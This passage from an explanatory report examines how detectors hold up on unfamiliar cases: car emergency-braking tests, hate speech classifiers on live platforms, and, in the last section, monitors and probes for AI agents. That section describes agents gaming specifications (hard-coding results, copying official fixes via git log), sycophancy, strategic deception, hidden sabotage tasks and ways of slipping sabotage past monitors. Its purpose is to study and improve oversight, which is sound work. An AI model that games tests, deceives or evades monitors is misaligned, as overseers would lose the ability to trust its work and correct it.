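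These tests can catch a system that mistakes a metal plate or a parked car for an obstacle in its path, but they cannot usefully bound the rate of needless braking over billions of miles. If an evaluator ran each scenario 100 times without a false activation, the system could still brake needlessly in up to about 3% of such encounters, by the zero-failure bound. The result would not show how often the system brakes for things the tests left out, such as a shadow, a plastic bag or a car turning off the road.

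The test conditions also exclude some things that might cause camera or radar errors. The track must be dry, smooth and nearly level, with no rain or fog. The car does not drive toward a low sun or pass under a bridge or overhead sign. Apart from the test objects, nothing may stand within 7.4 meters of either side of the car's path.

Americans drive about three trillion miles a year and have 2.2 million rear-end crashes, or roughly one every 1.4 million miles. If emergency braking activated correctly once for each of those crashes, one needless activation every 1.4 million miles would be enough to make half of all activations false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that needless activations happen no more often than that, a car would need to drive about four million miles in ordinary conditions without one.

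This target is stricter than it needs to be. Many dangerous situations never become police-reported crashes, so braking is correct more often than the calculation assumes. A needless stop is also usually much less harmful than a crash, so a system could be acceptable with precision well below 50%. Regulators would still need evidence from ordinary roads to determine whether a system met any such target.

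Carmakers could collect data on false alarms through silent trials in customers' cars, checking a sample of the cases in which a new version would have braked. NHTSA considered data-storage and documentation requirements as alternatives to the false-activation tests, but kept the tests in its rule.

The rule has not yet taken effect for new cars. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, challenged it in court, and the case has been on hold since February 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. The agency also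 asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay", as Perez reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026). NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year. A delay would postpone some of that benefit, but most new cars already have some form of emergency braking, which will continue to prevent crashes.

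Standard 127 would also make it harder to switch emergency braking off. With a few exceptions, carmakers may not provide a control that disables it or makes it too weak to pass the tests, and the braking must normally return to its full setting each time the car starts. One exception allows it to be switched off when another system in the vehicle would interfere with it. Uber and Volvo gave a similar reason for switching it off in Tempe.

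## Hate speech classifiers on one ordinary day of Twitter, and after

Social media platforms use classifiers to find hate speech because moderators cannot read every post. A classifier gives each post a score, and the platform removes the highest-scoring posts or sends them to a moderator. Researchers often test these classifiers on posts they collected by searching for slurs or heated topics, where hate speech is far more common than on the platform as a whole. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested them on tweets from one ordinary day, without selecting for particular words or topics.

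The researchers started with about 375 million tweets, everything users posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022. After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 tweets at random in each of eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They drew another 20,000 from each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three annotators labeled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets.

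A tweet counted as hateful if it attacked or threatened people because of a characteristic such as race, religion, gender or politics. Insults and swearing that didn't attack people for such a characteristic counted only as offensive. Hate made up 0.7% of tweets on average, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

Tonneau and colleagues tested open-source classifiers for each language and Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. They also asked two small general-purpose language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, whether each post was hateful. For comparison, they ran the same models on two kinds of staged test, a pool of existing labeled academic datasets and a set of functional tests, which are short sentences that experts write to probe one ability at a time. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the English functional tests, which pair hateful sentences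 with harmless ones that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants," which differs by one word from a hateful sentence.

The models' mean average precision was 87.2% on the functional tests, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

### What average precision measures

Average precision is calculated from a list of posts sorted from the highest score to the lowest. For each hateful post, the calculation takes the share of posts from the top of the list through that post that are hateful. Average precision is the mean of those shares. If a list contains two hateful posts, in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 75%.

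A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random ranking scores roughly the base rate, because the top of a shuffled list contains about the same share of hate as the rest. The three results therefore have very different random baselines.

| Test | Share of posts that are hateful | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Functional tests | about 69% | 87.2% |
| Academic datasets | 5% to 42% in five examples | 40% |
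| Random tweets | 0.7% | 9.4% |

Hateful examples make up 68.8% of the functional tests in English and 69.7% across the ten languages that *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) added. The hateful share varies much more among academic datasets. Two widely used English ones are 5.0% and 5.8% hateful, according to *Checking HateCheck* (2022). *Multilingual HateCheck* describes a Portuguese dataset with 31.5% and a Spanish one with 41.5%. The largest Indonesian dataset surveyed in *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has 42%.

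Tonneau and colleagues pooled the datasets for each language, so the base rate of each pool depends on the mix. One of the English classifiers did no better than guessing on the functional tests (65.9%) and hardly better on the random tweets (0.6%, with a base rate of 0.4%). If it was also guessing on the academic posts, its score of 21.7% there suggests that about a fifth of them were hateful.

The models' average precision fell from 87.2% on the functional tests to 9.4% on the tweets. Much of that fall could come from hate speech being rarer in the tweets, since a random guesser's score would also have fallen, from about 69% to 0.7%. Average precision alone cannot show how much. The models scored 1.3 times as high as a guesser on the functional tests and about 13 times as high on the tweets, but these ratios can't be compared directly, because even a perfect model could score only 1.45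 times as high as a guesser on the functional tests.

### Reviewing one tweet in ten

In the same study, Tonneau and colleagues also calculated how much hate moderators would catch if they reviewed only the tweets that the best model for each language or country ranked highest. The precision in the last column follows from the average base rate of 0.7%.

| Share of all tweets reviewed | Share of hate caught, in most samples | Share of reviewed tweets that are hateful |
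|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% to 40% | about 14% to 28% |
| 10% | 70% to 90% | about 5% to 6% |

When moderators review 10% of tweets, nearly all of what they read is harmless, so the false-positive rate is a little under 10%. If the model catches 80% of the hate at that threshold, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 95% on a test set where 69% of the examples are hateful, as in the functional tests. The two rows also imply an AUC of at least 0.8 to 0.9 in most of the samples, even if the model ordered tweets randomly within each band. The revised Epic sepsis model has a similar AUC.

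The best classifiers were therefore fairly good at separating hateful tweets from others. The difference in base rates is large enough to explain the gap between their results on the functional tests and on Twitter, so the gap is not evidence that they lost this ability.

Low precision still makes the classifiers labor-intensive to use. Reviewing 10% of English tweets would mean reading 5.1 million a day. At ten seconds each, that would take about 14,000 hours, or nearly 1,800 people working eight-hour shifts. In Turkish, the same effort would catch only 40% of the hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues concluded that removing posts without human review would cause too many mistakes.

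A platform might need fewer reviewers than this, because it can also use private models, reports from users and the history of each account. It might care more about how many people see hateful posts than about how many are posted. The study covers only text from one platform on one day. Its two general-purpose language models had 8 billion parameters each, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current models. Some samples contain very few hateful tweets, with only 31 from Kenya.

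### Classifiers that changed places

The academic tests seem to have been misleading in a way that base rates cannot easily explain. Every model in a test faces the same base rate, so if only the base rate changed between tests, the models should rank in a similar order, but in Spanish and Indonesian the order was reversed.

| Language and model | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
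| Spanish, best open-source model on academic data | 72.6% | 8.2% |
| Spanish, Perspective | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| Indonesian, open-source model | 90.2% | 3.5% |
| Indonesian, Perspective | 65.5% | 11.1% |

The Spanish difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the Indonesian one is less certain. Tonneau and colleagues say Perspective did better on real tweets because its developers designed it to work on unfamiliar data. The open-source models may also have trained on some of the academic posts used to test them. A platform that chose its Spanish classifier by its score on academic datasets would have picked one that did much worse on Twitter.

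Many false alarms were offensive posts that did not meet the definition of hate. On average, these made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. In a dataset with many hateful posts, a classifier can do well by flagging swearing and insults. On Twitter, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones everywhere, by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. Other false alarms quoted someone else's hate speech, or were replies that might have been hateful but made no sense without the rest of the conversation.

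The classifiers also missed kinds of hate that academic datasets rarely cover. Political hate was more common on Twitter than in academic data in two thirds of the samples, and it made up 66% of all hate in German. In 10 of the 12 samples, it was overrepresented among the hateful tweets the classifiers missed. Religious hate, which researchers have studied more, was underrepresented among missed tweets in 10 samples.

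Detection worked better where the targets in academic datasets matched those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), but it did not correlate significantly with the amount of training data. This comparison has only 12 data points, and some of them overlap, such as English and the United States. Detection was again measured by average precision, which rises with the base rate. India had both the highest score and the most hate, so its close match of targets may not be the only reason it scored well.

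Part of the mismatch comes from different definitions of hate. In the functional tests, attacks on groups such as women, Muslims and immigrants count as hate, but "Death to all capitalists" counts as harmless because capitalists are not a protected group. The annotators of the random tweets labeled "Greens are vermin" as hateful. So a classifier that applied the tests' narrower definition perfectly would still miss political hate in the random tweets. The same problem arose with the original Epic model, which looked better when researchers defined sepsis by billing codes.

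The results from Nigeria support this explanation. An open-source classifier built for Nigerian tweets scored 30.9% there, while Perspective scored 8.6%. The open-source classifier's developers had used a definition and instructions that partly overlapped with those for the new sample.

### Random and chronological splits

The sample from September 2022 cannot show how performance changes over time. To study this drift, researchers often split one dataset in two ways. In a random split, the training and test posts come from the same period. In a chronological split, all the test posts come after the training posts, as they do when a platform deploys a classifier. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) makes the same distinction for attack-detection software, and uses the term "temporal bias" for the error of including samples from after the test period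 in the training data.

*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compares the two splits on five datasets. The table gives the F1 score of a language model trained on each dataset. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, averaged here over abusive and harmless posts.

| Dataset | Period covered | F1, random split | F1, chronological split |
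|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 |
| Italian, hate against immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 |

*HALTT* (2026) says that other studies consistently found sharp drops in performance on posts from a distant period, but these results are less uniform. Performance dropped sharply on two of the three datasets that covered more than a year but hardly changed on the Chinese one, which covered the longest period. Jin and colleagues suggest that a dataset about sexism alone may cover fewer topics and so change less.

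Jin and colleagues kept the share of abusive posts the same in every split, so base-rate shift cannot explain the drops. A general-purpose model that had not trained on the dataset scored 64.3 on the random English test posts and 71.5 on the later ones, so the later posts were not harder in themselves. The trained model apparently did worse on them because what it had learned from the earlier posts helped less.

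The classifier may have learned to recognize particular authors rather than abusive language in general. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that one author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets in this English dataset and another wrote 90% of the racist ones. A random split puts tweets by the same authors in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by recognizing their style or favorite subjects. The 17-point loss may therefore reflect an overly easy random split as well as changes in language.

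Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, used the same English dataset and found a smaller loss. They tested models on tweets from 11 days in March 2015. Models trained only on earlier tweets were 4.5 percentage points less accurate than models trained on the same amount of data with some tweets from those 11 days included.

Some of this loss came from a change in how common hateful tweets were. The relative gap between the two kinds of model averaged 5.2%, but shrank to 3.1% when Ushio and Camacho-Collados gave both the same share of hateful training tweets. They did this by discarding tweets, so less training data may also have narrowed the gap. Many of the tweets were about particular events, including an Australian cooking show, and a model that had never seen tweets about an event was at a disadvantage.

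### Six years of Reddit posts

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on English-language Reddit posts written in each year from 2017 to 2022. On later posts, most models were worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognizing harmless ones. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 0.76 on hateful posts from 2017 and 0.60 on those from 2022.

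Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that models rely too much on older meanings of words. For example, "gammon" once meant only a kind of ham, but it underwent a concept shift in Britain and is now also a political insult.

However, the posts' base rate also changed, as the published scores of another model reveal. FLAN-T5-small never correctly flagged a hateful post and apparently labeled everything harmless. If h is the share of posts that really are harmless, such a model's F1 score on harmless posts is

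F1 = 2h / (1 + h)

Its score rose from 0.67 in 2017 to 0.83 in 2022, so the hateful share must have fallen from about 50% to 29%.

F1 includes precision, so it falls when hate becomes rarer. Combining these shares with GPT-4o's scores implies that it caught about 80% of hateful posts in both years, while its false-positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%. The lower share of hateful posts alone would have reduced its F1 score on them from 0.76 to about 0.63, which accounts for most of the apparent decline.

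By the same calculation, however, the sensitivity of Google's FLAN-T5-xl fell from about 73% to 66%, and its false-positive rate rose from about 22% to 30%. The 2017 results appear to come from only about 120 posts, so chance could explain changes of this size.

A second experiment gives cleaner evidence about new words. Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word, keeping the meaning the same. GPT-4o changed its answer for 9% of the sentences, FLAN-T5-large for 16% and Perspective for 3%. A base-rate shift could not have caused these changes, because the sentences were otherwise identical.

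They also compared how the 20 models ranked on four ordinary hate speech benchmarks and on the Reddit posts. The correlations were slightly negative, from −0.15 to −0.28, which would mean that models that did better on the benchmarks tended to do worse on the Reddit posts, but every 90% confidence interval included zero. The comparison is a reason not to assume that benchmark rankings reliably predict performance over time, but with so few models it does not show that they are useless for this.

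### Users who evade the classifier

Language changes whether or not anyone is monitoring it. Users also change what they write to get past a classifier, which sepsis patients and pedestrians do not do. Someone whose post disappears can try different spellings until one stays up. Retraining on recent posts may help a classifier recognize new slang, but users trying to evade it can then adapt to the retrained version.

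The functional tests isolate one simple form of evasion, changing how a word is typed. In the 2020 English version, Perspective recognized 98.6% of plain statements of hatred toward a group. It recognized 74% of hateful sentences with spaces between the letters of a word and 68% of those with digits in place of letters, though people can read both easily. Perspective's developers have updated it since then, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

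Users can also express hate in code, without using slurs or naming a group. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Jigsaw, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. All five missed too much coded hate. They also wrongly flagged posts that argued against hate and posts in which members of a group reclaimed a slur. Lowering the threshold to catch more coded hate would silence more of the people the services are supposed to protect.

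Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, tested a classifier on ordinary change over time and on deliberately difficult posts. They trained one version on earlier comments from the public dataset Civil Comments and tested it on comments from 2017. They trained another on the Jigsaw dataset of toxic comments and tested it on DynaHate, a dataset of posts that people wrote to fool a classifier. They set each classifier's threshold to catch 85% of toxic posts in data like its training data. They then updated each classifier with 800 new examples, mostly ones it was likely to get wrong. The false-positive rates in the table are calculated from the published accuracy and miss figures.

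| Test posts | Sensitivity before update | Sensitivity after update | False-positive rate before update | False-positive rate after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later comments | 84.5% | 87.8% | about 22% | about 21% |
| Posts written to fool a classifier | 71.1% | 85.2% | about 63% | about 71% |

On the later comments, sensitivity was almost exactly what Xin and colleagues had aimed for, and the update improved it without adding false alarms. On the DynaHate posts, the original classifier could barely tell toxic posts from harmless ones. The update raised sensitivity by 14 points, but the updated classifier flagged 71% of the harmless posts, too many for a platform to use it at that threshold.

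The weak performance on DynaHate doesn't measure evasion alone, because the two datasets come from different sources, and DynaHate covers hate speech while the other covers toxic comments in general. The people who wrote the posts also weren't trying to fool this particular classifier. On a live platform, users could keep trying to fool it after each update.

Xin and colleagues also tested ways to detect drift automatically. A general comparison of the wording of old and new posts raised no alarm in either case, even though the classifier was failing badly in one. A measure of missed toxic posts did raise an alarm, but it required knowing which posts were toxic, and a platform learns that only after people review posts that the classifier let through.

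Training on posts written to fool a classifier does not necessarily prepare it for ordinary change either. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested four versions of one model, each trained on one more round of such posts than the last. The version trained on the fewest rounds had the best average score on the Reddit posts.

### YouTube without most of its reviewers

Platforms usually have people check much of what their classifiers flag. YouTube did this too until March 2020, when the pandemic forced it to send many reviewers home. In normal times, reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos each quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With fewer reviewers, YouTube could either remove less or let its software remove videos nobody had checked. It chose the second option, knowing that this would take down some harmless videos.

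TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives most of the figures below. The number of videos reinstated in the first quarter follows from YouTube's statement that one in four appeals succeeded.

| 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
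| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Tubefilter (2020) reports 6.1 million removals in the first quarter, which makes the increase slightly smaller. Removals rose most steeply where YouTube had decided to accept the most mistakes, with those for violent extremism rising from about 260,000 to 921,000.

YouTube had dropped the human check that filtered out false alarms and had deliberately widened the range of videos it removed, so these figures do not mean that its software had become worse. The company reduced the harm from mistakes by not penalizing most users whose videos it removed without human review.

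The figures also don't show how many removals were wrong. The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals, about double the share in the previous quarter. That is a minimum for the error rate, because some people with a valid complaint did not appeal. Half of all appeals succeeded, but people are more likely to appeal when they think they are right, so the error rate among all removals was probably much lower than half. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views and that 3.2 million were spam, which few uploaders would bother to appeal.

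By September 2020, YouTube was bringing more reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said that the machines could not be as precise as people.

Appeals are even less informative when a platform cannot process them. The digital rights group EFF found that Instagram removed more than 380,000 posts for alleged terrorist content in the same quarter and recorded no appeals, down from about 8,100 the quarter before. Instagram's parent company, Facebook, had warned users that it might not consider their appeals. Measuring mistakes by successful appeals would therefore have given a count of zero for that quarter.

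### Meta's narrower enforcement

Meta, Facebook's parent company, moved in the opposite direction in January 2025. It said that one or two of every ten removals might be mistakes, which implies a precision of 80% to 90%. It limited its automated searches to illegal content and the most serious violations. For less serious ones, it said it would wait for user reports, accepting more misses in return for fewer false alarms.

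Meta later reported that by the first quarter of 2025 its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, while bullying and violent content had become slightly more common. A platform that removes less content should make fewer enforcement mistakes even if its classifiers are no better.

The EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. If a platform bases its error rate on successful appeals, the figure will have the same weakness as YouTube's. Checking a random sample of removals would give a better estimate of precision, but it wouldn't measure how much hate the classifier missed. To measure that, a platform would have to label a random sample of the posts it left up, as Tonneau and colleagues did for one day of Twitter.

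## Experiments with detectors of AI misbehaviour on unfamiliar cases

Some AI agents that write code, run commands and use websites cheat at their tasks or mislead the people they work for. Most automated monitors for such agents are either language models that read the transcript or small classifiers that read the agent's internal state. Both can do well on the kinds of misbehaviour their developers had in mind, and researchers have been testing how well they do on cases that look different.

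### Prompted monitors and probes

A prompted monitor is a language model with instructions to judge another model's transcript. The simplest prompt that Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested in *AutoMonitor-Bench* instructs the model to act as a safety auditor and answer true or false on whether a "student's" response to a task shows misbehaviour. The monitor needs no training, and anyone can change what it looks for by editing the prompt. But it has to read the full transcript. According to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a monitor about as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of running the system.

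A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, the numbers a language model computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word). To build one, researchers run labeled examples through the model, record the activations at one or more layers, and train the classifier to separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations at each token and averages the sums:

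score = (1/n) × Σ (w · xⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, and w is the list of weights learned in training. The model already computes these activations, so a probe adds very little computation. The Gemini probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as the language models that Kramár and colleagues compared them with. However, only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe, and its weights work only for the model it was trained on.

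### Twenty-two monitors on paired cases

AutoMonitor-Bench contains 3,010 cases in three categories.

| Category | Cases | Example of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 1,172 | Writing insecure code |
| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | Dropping a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one |
| Specification gaming | 876 | Hard-coding a result to pass a test |

Each harmful response is paired with a harmless response to the same request, so a monitor cannot do well just by recognizing suspicious-looking requests. Yang and colleagues also tried to make the labels checkable. They kept a sycophancy case only if the same model had answered correctly before they added the misleading suggestion. For specification gaming, they wrote an opportunity to cheat into the prompt, such as a statement that the system would rely on the model's own report of whether the tests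 had passed. Two reviewers then had to agree that the model had gamed the task. Yang and colleagues accepted that this made the cases less natural.

Miss rates among the 22 models tested as monitors ranged from less than 10% to about 70%, and models with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). The table shows results for four of the models with two prompts, one asking only for a verdict and the other also asking for quotations as evidence.

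| Monitor | Misses, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

For three of the four, asking for evidence worked like lowering the threshold. Only Qwen3-14B improved on both measures.

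These false-positive rates would be unworkable where misbehaviour is rare. With the simpler prompt, 70% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's alarms would be correct on a test set that was half misbehaviour, but only about one in 420 would be correct if one response in a thousand were misbehaviour. The share of correct alarms in real use would probably be higher, because most ordinary work contains no planted temptation and should set off fewer false alarms. Yang and colleagues chose mainly inexpensive models, and all four in the table are now old, so the results are a weak guide to today's best monitors.

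Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is more relevant to unfamiliar cases. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to detect misbehaviour using examples that are easy to produce in bulk. After training on insecure code, the model's miss rate on new examples of insecure code fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms, but its miss rate on specification gaming in coding tasks rose from 49% to 86%. After training on the whole collection of 153,581 examples, it still missed 70% of specification gaming.

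Results for the larger Qwen3-8B suggest that the monitor had little ability to begin with, although the preceding result looks like a loss of ability. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B raised an alarm on specification gaming in code.

| | Before training | After training on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on gaming | 57% | 10% |
| Alarms on harmless responses | 47% | 1% |

The untrained monitor flagged gaming only 10 percentage points more often than harmless code, and the trained one 9 points more often. On these coding tasks, training had mostly made the monitor flag less code of both kinds. It still flagged outputs on other tasks, including 66% of harmful answers to ordinary questions. Training the 4B model on sycophancy had the opposite effect. It then missed little misbehaviour in almost every category, but its false-positive rates were between 64% and 93%.

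### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect users asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is misuse by people rather than misbehaviour by an AI, but the inputs shift in the same kind of way. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens and on conversations in which the attack emerges over several turns.

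The designs differ mainly in how they combine the scores of individual tokens. A linear probe averages them, while an attention probe is trained to give some tokens more weight than others. Other designs use the highest score in the prompt, either for a single token or averaged over a window of ten.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
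|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 14% | 99% | 0.5% | 63% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0% | 36% |
| Highest single tokens (20 sets of weights) | 10% | 0% | 82% | 21% |
| Highest ten-token window | 9% | 3% | 1.2% | 26% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 9% | 6% | 0.7% | 14% |

Averaging fails because it dilutes the signal. A 100-token attack in a prompt of 900,000 tokens contributes one part in 9,000 to the average. Taking the maximum avoids this but gives harmless text more chances to produce a high score by accident. Suppose each ten-token window has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has 100 separate windows and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, so a test on short prompts would hardly detect the problem. A harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens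 has 90,000 windows, and its chance is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^90,000, or about 59%.

The ten-token window, the design Kramár and colleagues selected, largely avoided both errors even though it was trained without long prompts. The ordinary attention probe did equally well once they trained it on long prompts, but that training took 22 times as much compute. Its original failure therefore came from its training data, not from a lack of necessary information in the activations.

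Other changes were harder to handle. The selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included some. When Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise attacks inside stories, the probe missed 42% and the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. These rates also depend on the thresholds, which the researchers set by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a miss, because attacks are rare.

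In one setup, a probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to a prompted monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for every case, though the uncertainty in the error rates was large.

Google drew on the findings for the probes it now runs in Gemini, but the figures here come from test sets. The researchers made the long prompts by surrounding short requests with public code, and a real attacker might spread the harmful part more widely through a long prompt.

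Prompted monitors also do worse on longer inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 11% of the short attacks and 55% of the long ones. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger found that current frontier models also overlook a coding agent's dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts. Coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely used any longer than 100,000.

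### Probes for deception

Researchers have also trained probes to detect deception by the model itself. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes detected strategic deception in a large model with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999.

A detector with a high AUC can still be inadequate as a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe on agents that falsified information under pressure. The probe's AUC was 0.979, but with the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 57% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 19%. Those false-positive rates are for single turns, and an agent's run can have many. If harmless turns set off the probe independently, the 2% threshold would flag about a third of harmless 20-turn runs.

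### Disputed labels

All these scores depend on the evaluators knowing which test cases are deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind, disputes that they know this. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome. Whether a system is doing this depends on what it believes and wants, which evaluators often cannot determine from a transcript.

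A model may mislead people by reflex. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise not be trying to deceive her. A probe that detects this reflex might miss planned deception, and vice versa.

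The model may also be role-playing. In one case from MASK, a test of honesty, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as the agent, but it also described the agent's ramrod posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would probably write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

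Prompts can change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. An evaluator who labeled "I am Qwen" as a lie might be mislabeling an honest mistake.

Disputed labels distort a monitor's test results most when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts are deceptive and the people labeling them are wrong about one in 200. They would wrongly label about 5,000 honest transcripts as deceptive. A perfect monitor would not flag those transcripts, so when scored against the labels it would seem to miss 98% of the deception.

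### Falsehoods and actions

One way to avoid this problem is to label something simpler than deception. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. In most of their training data, the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the same transcript, so it can be labelled without guessing what the model believes. They assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 types, and made many of them by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply to an existing conversation.

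Despite this artificial training data, the probes did well on long runs by AI agents. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces, researchers give an agent an ordinary task and sometimes also a secret harmful one. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". The best probe had an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best prompted monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. More training data improved the results. These results are the best evidence so far that a detector can work on unfamiliar cases. The variety of the training data may explain why the probes did better than Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned monitors.

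The test still favoured the probes in some ways. The agents misbehaved because they had been told to. In a second set of longer runs, general questions led to false alarms, so the researchers asked directly about "a hidden side task". That wording describes their own experiment, and an agent that misbehaves for other reasons may not have anything like a side task.

In another experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having a particular goal, which was true for one and a lie for the other. The transcripts did not show which model was lying, but the probe caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. Smith and colleagues would still want evidence that the training had given the model the belief it was supposed to be hiding. They also point out that role-play makes falsehood, like deception, hard to judge,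 because it is unclear whether an actor's lines count as false statements.

Evaluators can avoid having to determine what a model believes by labelling its actions. If an agent was told to fix a program and instead disabled the test that the program failed, the record of its commands is enough to show it. Smith and colleagues accept that detecting such behaviour is useful and may be much easier, but they maintain that success at it would provide little evidence about strategic deception.

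For many purposes, a monitor only needs to detect a harmful action, not the reason for it. If an agent tidying a server deletes the only backup, a monitor should flag the deletion whether it was sabotage or carelessness. The reason matters afterwards, when the developer has to choose between rewriting the instructions and withdrawing the model. It is clear if the agent wrote that it wanted to prevent anyone from restoring the old version, but without that statement the transcript is consistent with both sabotage and carelessness.

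This also affects how rigorously evaluators can test a monitor. A team trying to slip sabotage past a monitor of intent will start by removing the incriminating sentence. The monitor then doesn't flag the case, but a careful human might not either, so evaluators can't tell whether the monitor made a mistake. If the team's goal is instead to delete the backup unnoticed, the monitor has clearly made a mistake each time the team succeeds.

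### Looking for misbehaviour nobody has listed

Labels based on actions work only for actions that someone has thought to prohibit. On SWE-bench, a test of whether agents can fix software bugs, some agents ran the command "git log", which shows a project's past and sometimes future changes, and copied the official fix. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, which described it as "a routine investigation step". The model identified the cheating only after they gave it the report of the problem.

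Their tool, Hodoscope, has no list of misbehaviours. It compares groups of runs, such as different models taking the same test, and picks out what one group does unusually often. A language model first summarizes each action in two lines, leaving out names and other details of the particular project. The software converts the summaries into points on a map, with similar actions close together. For each group, it then calculates

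difference at a point = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

and colours the map red where the difference is positive. A person clicks on points in the red areas and reads the actions.

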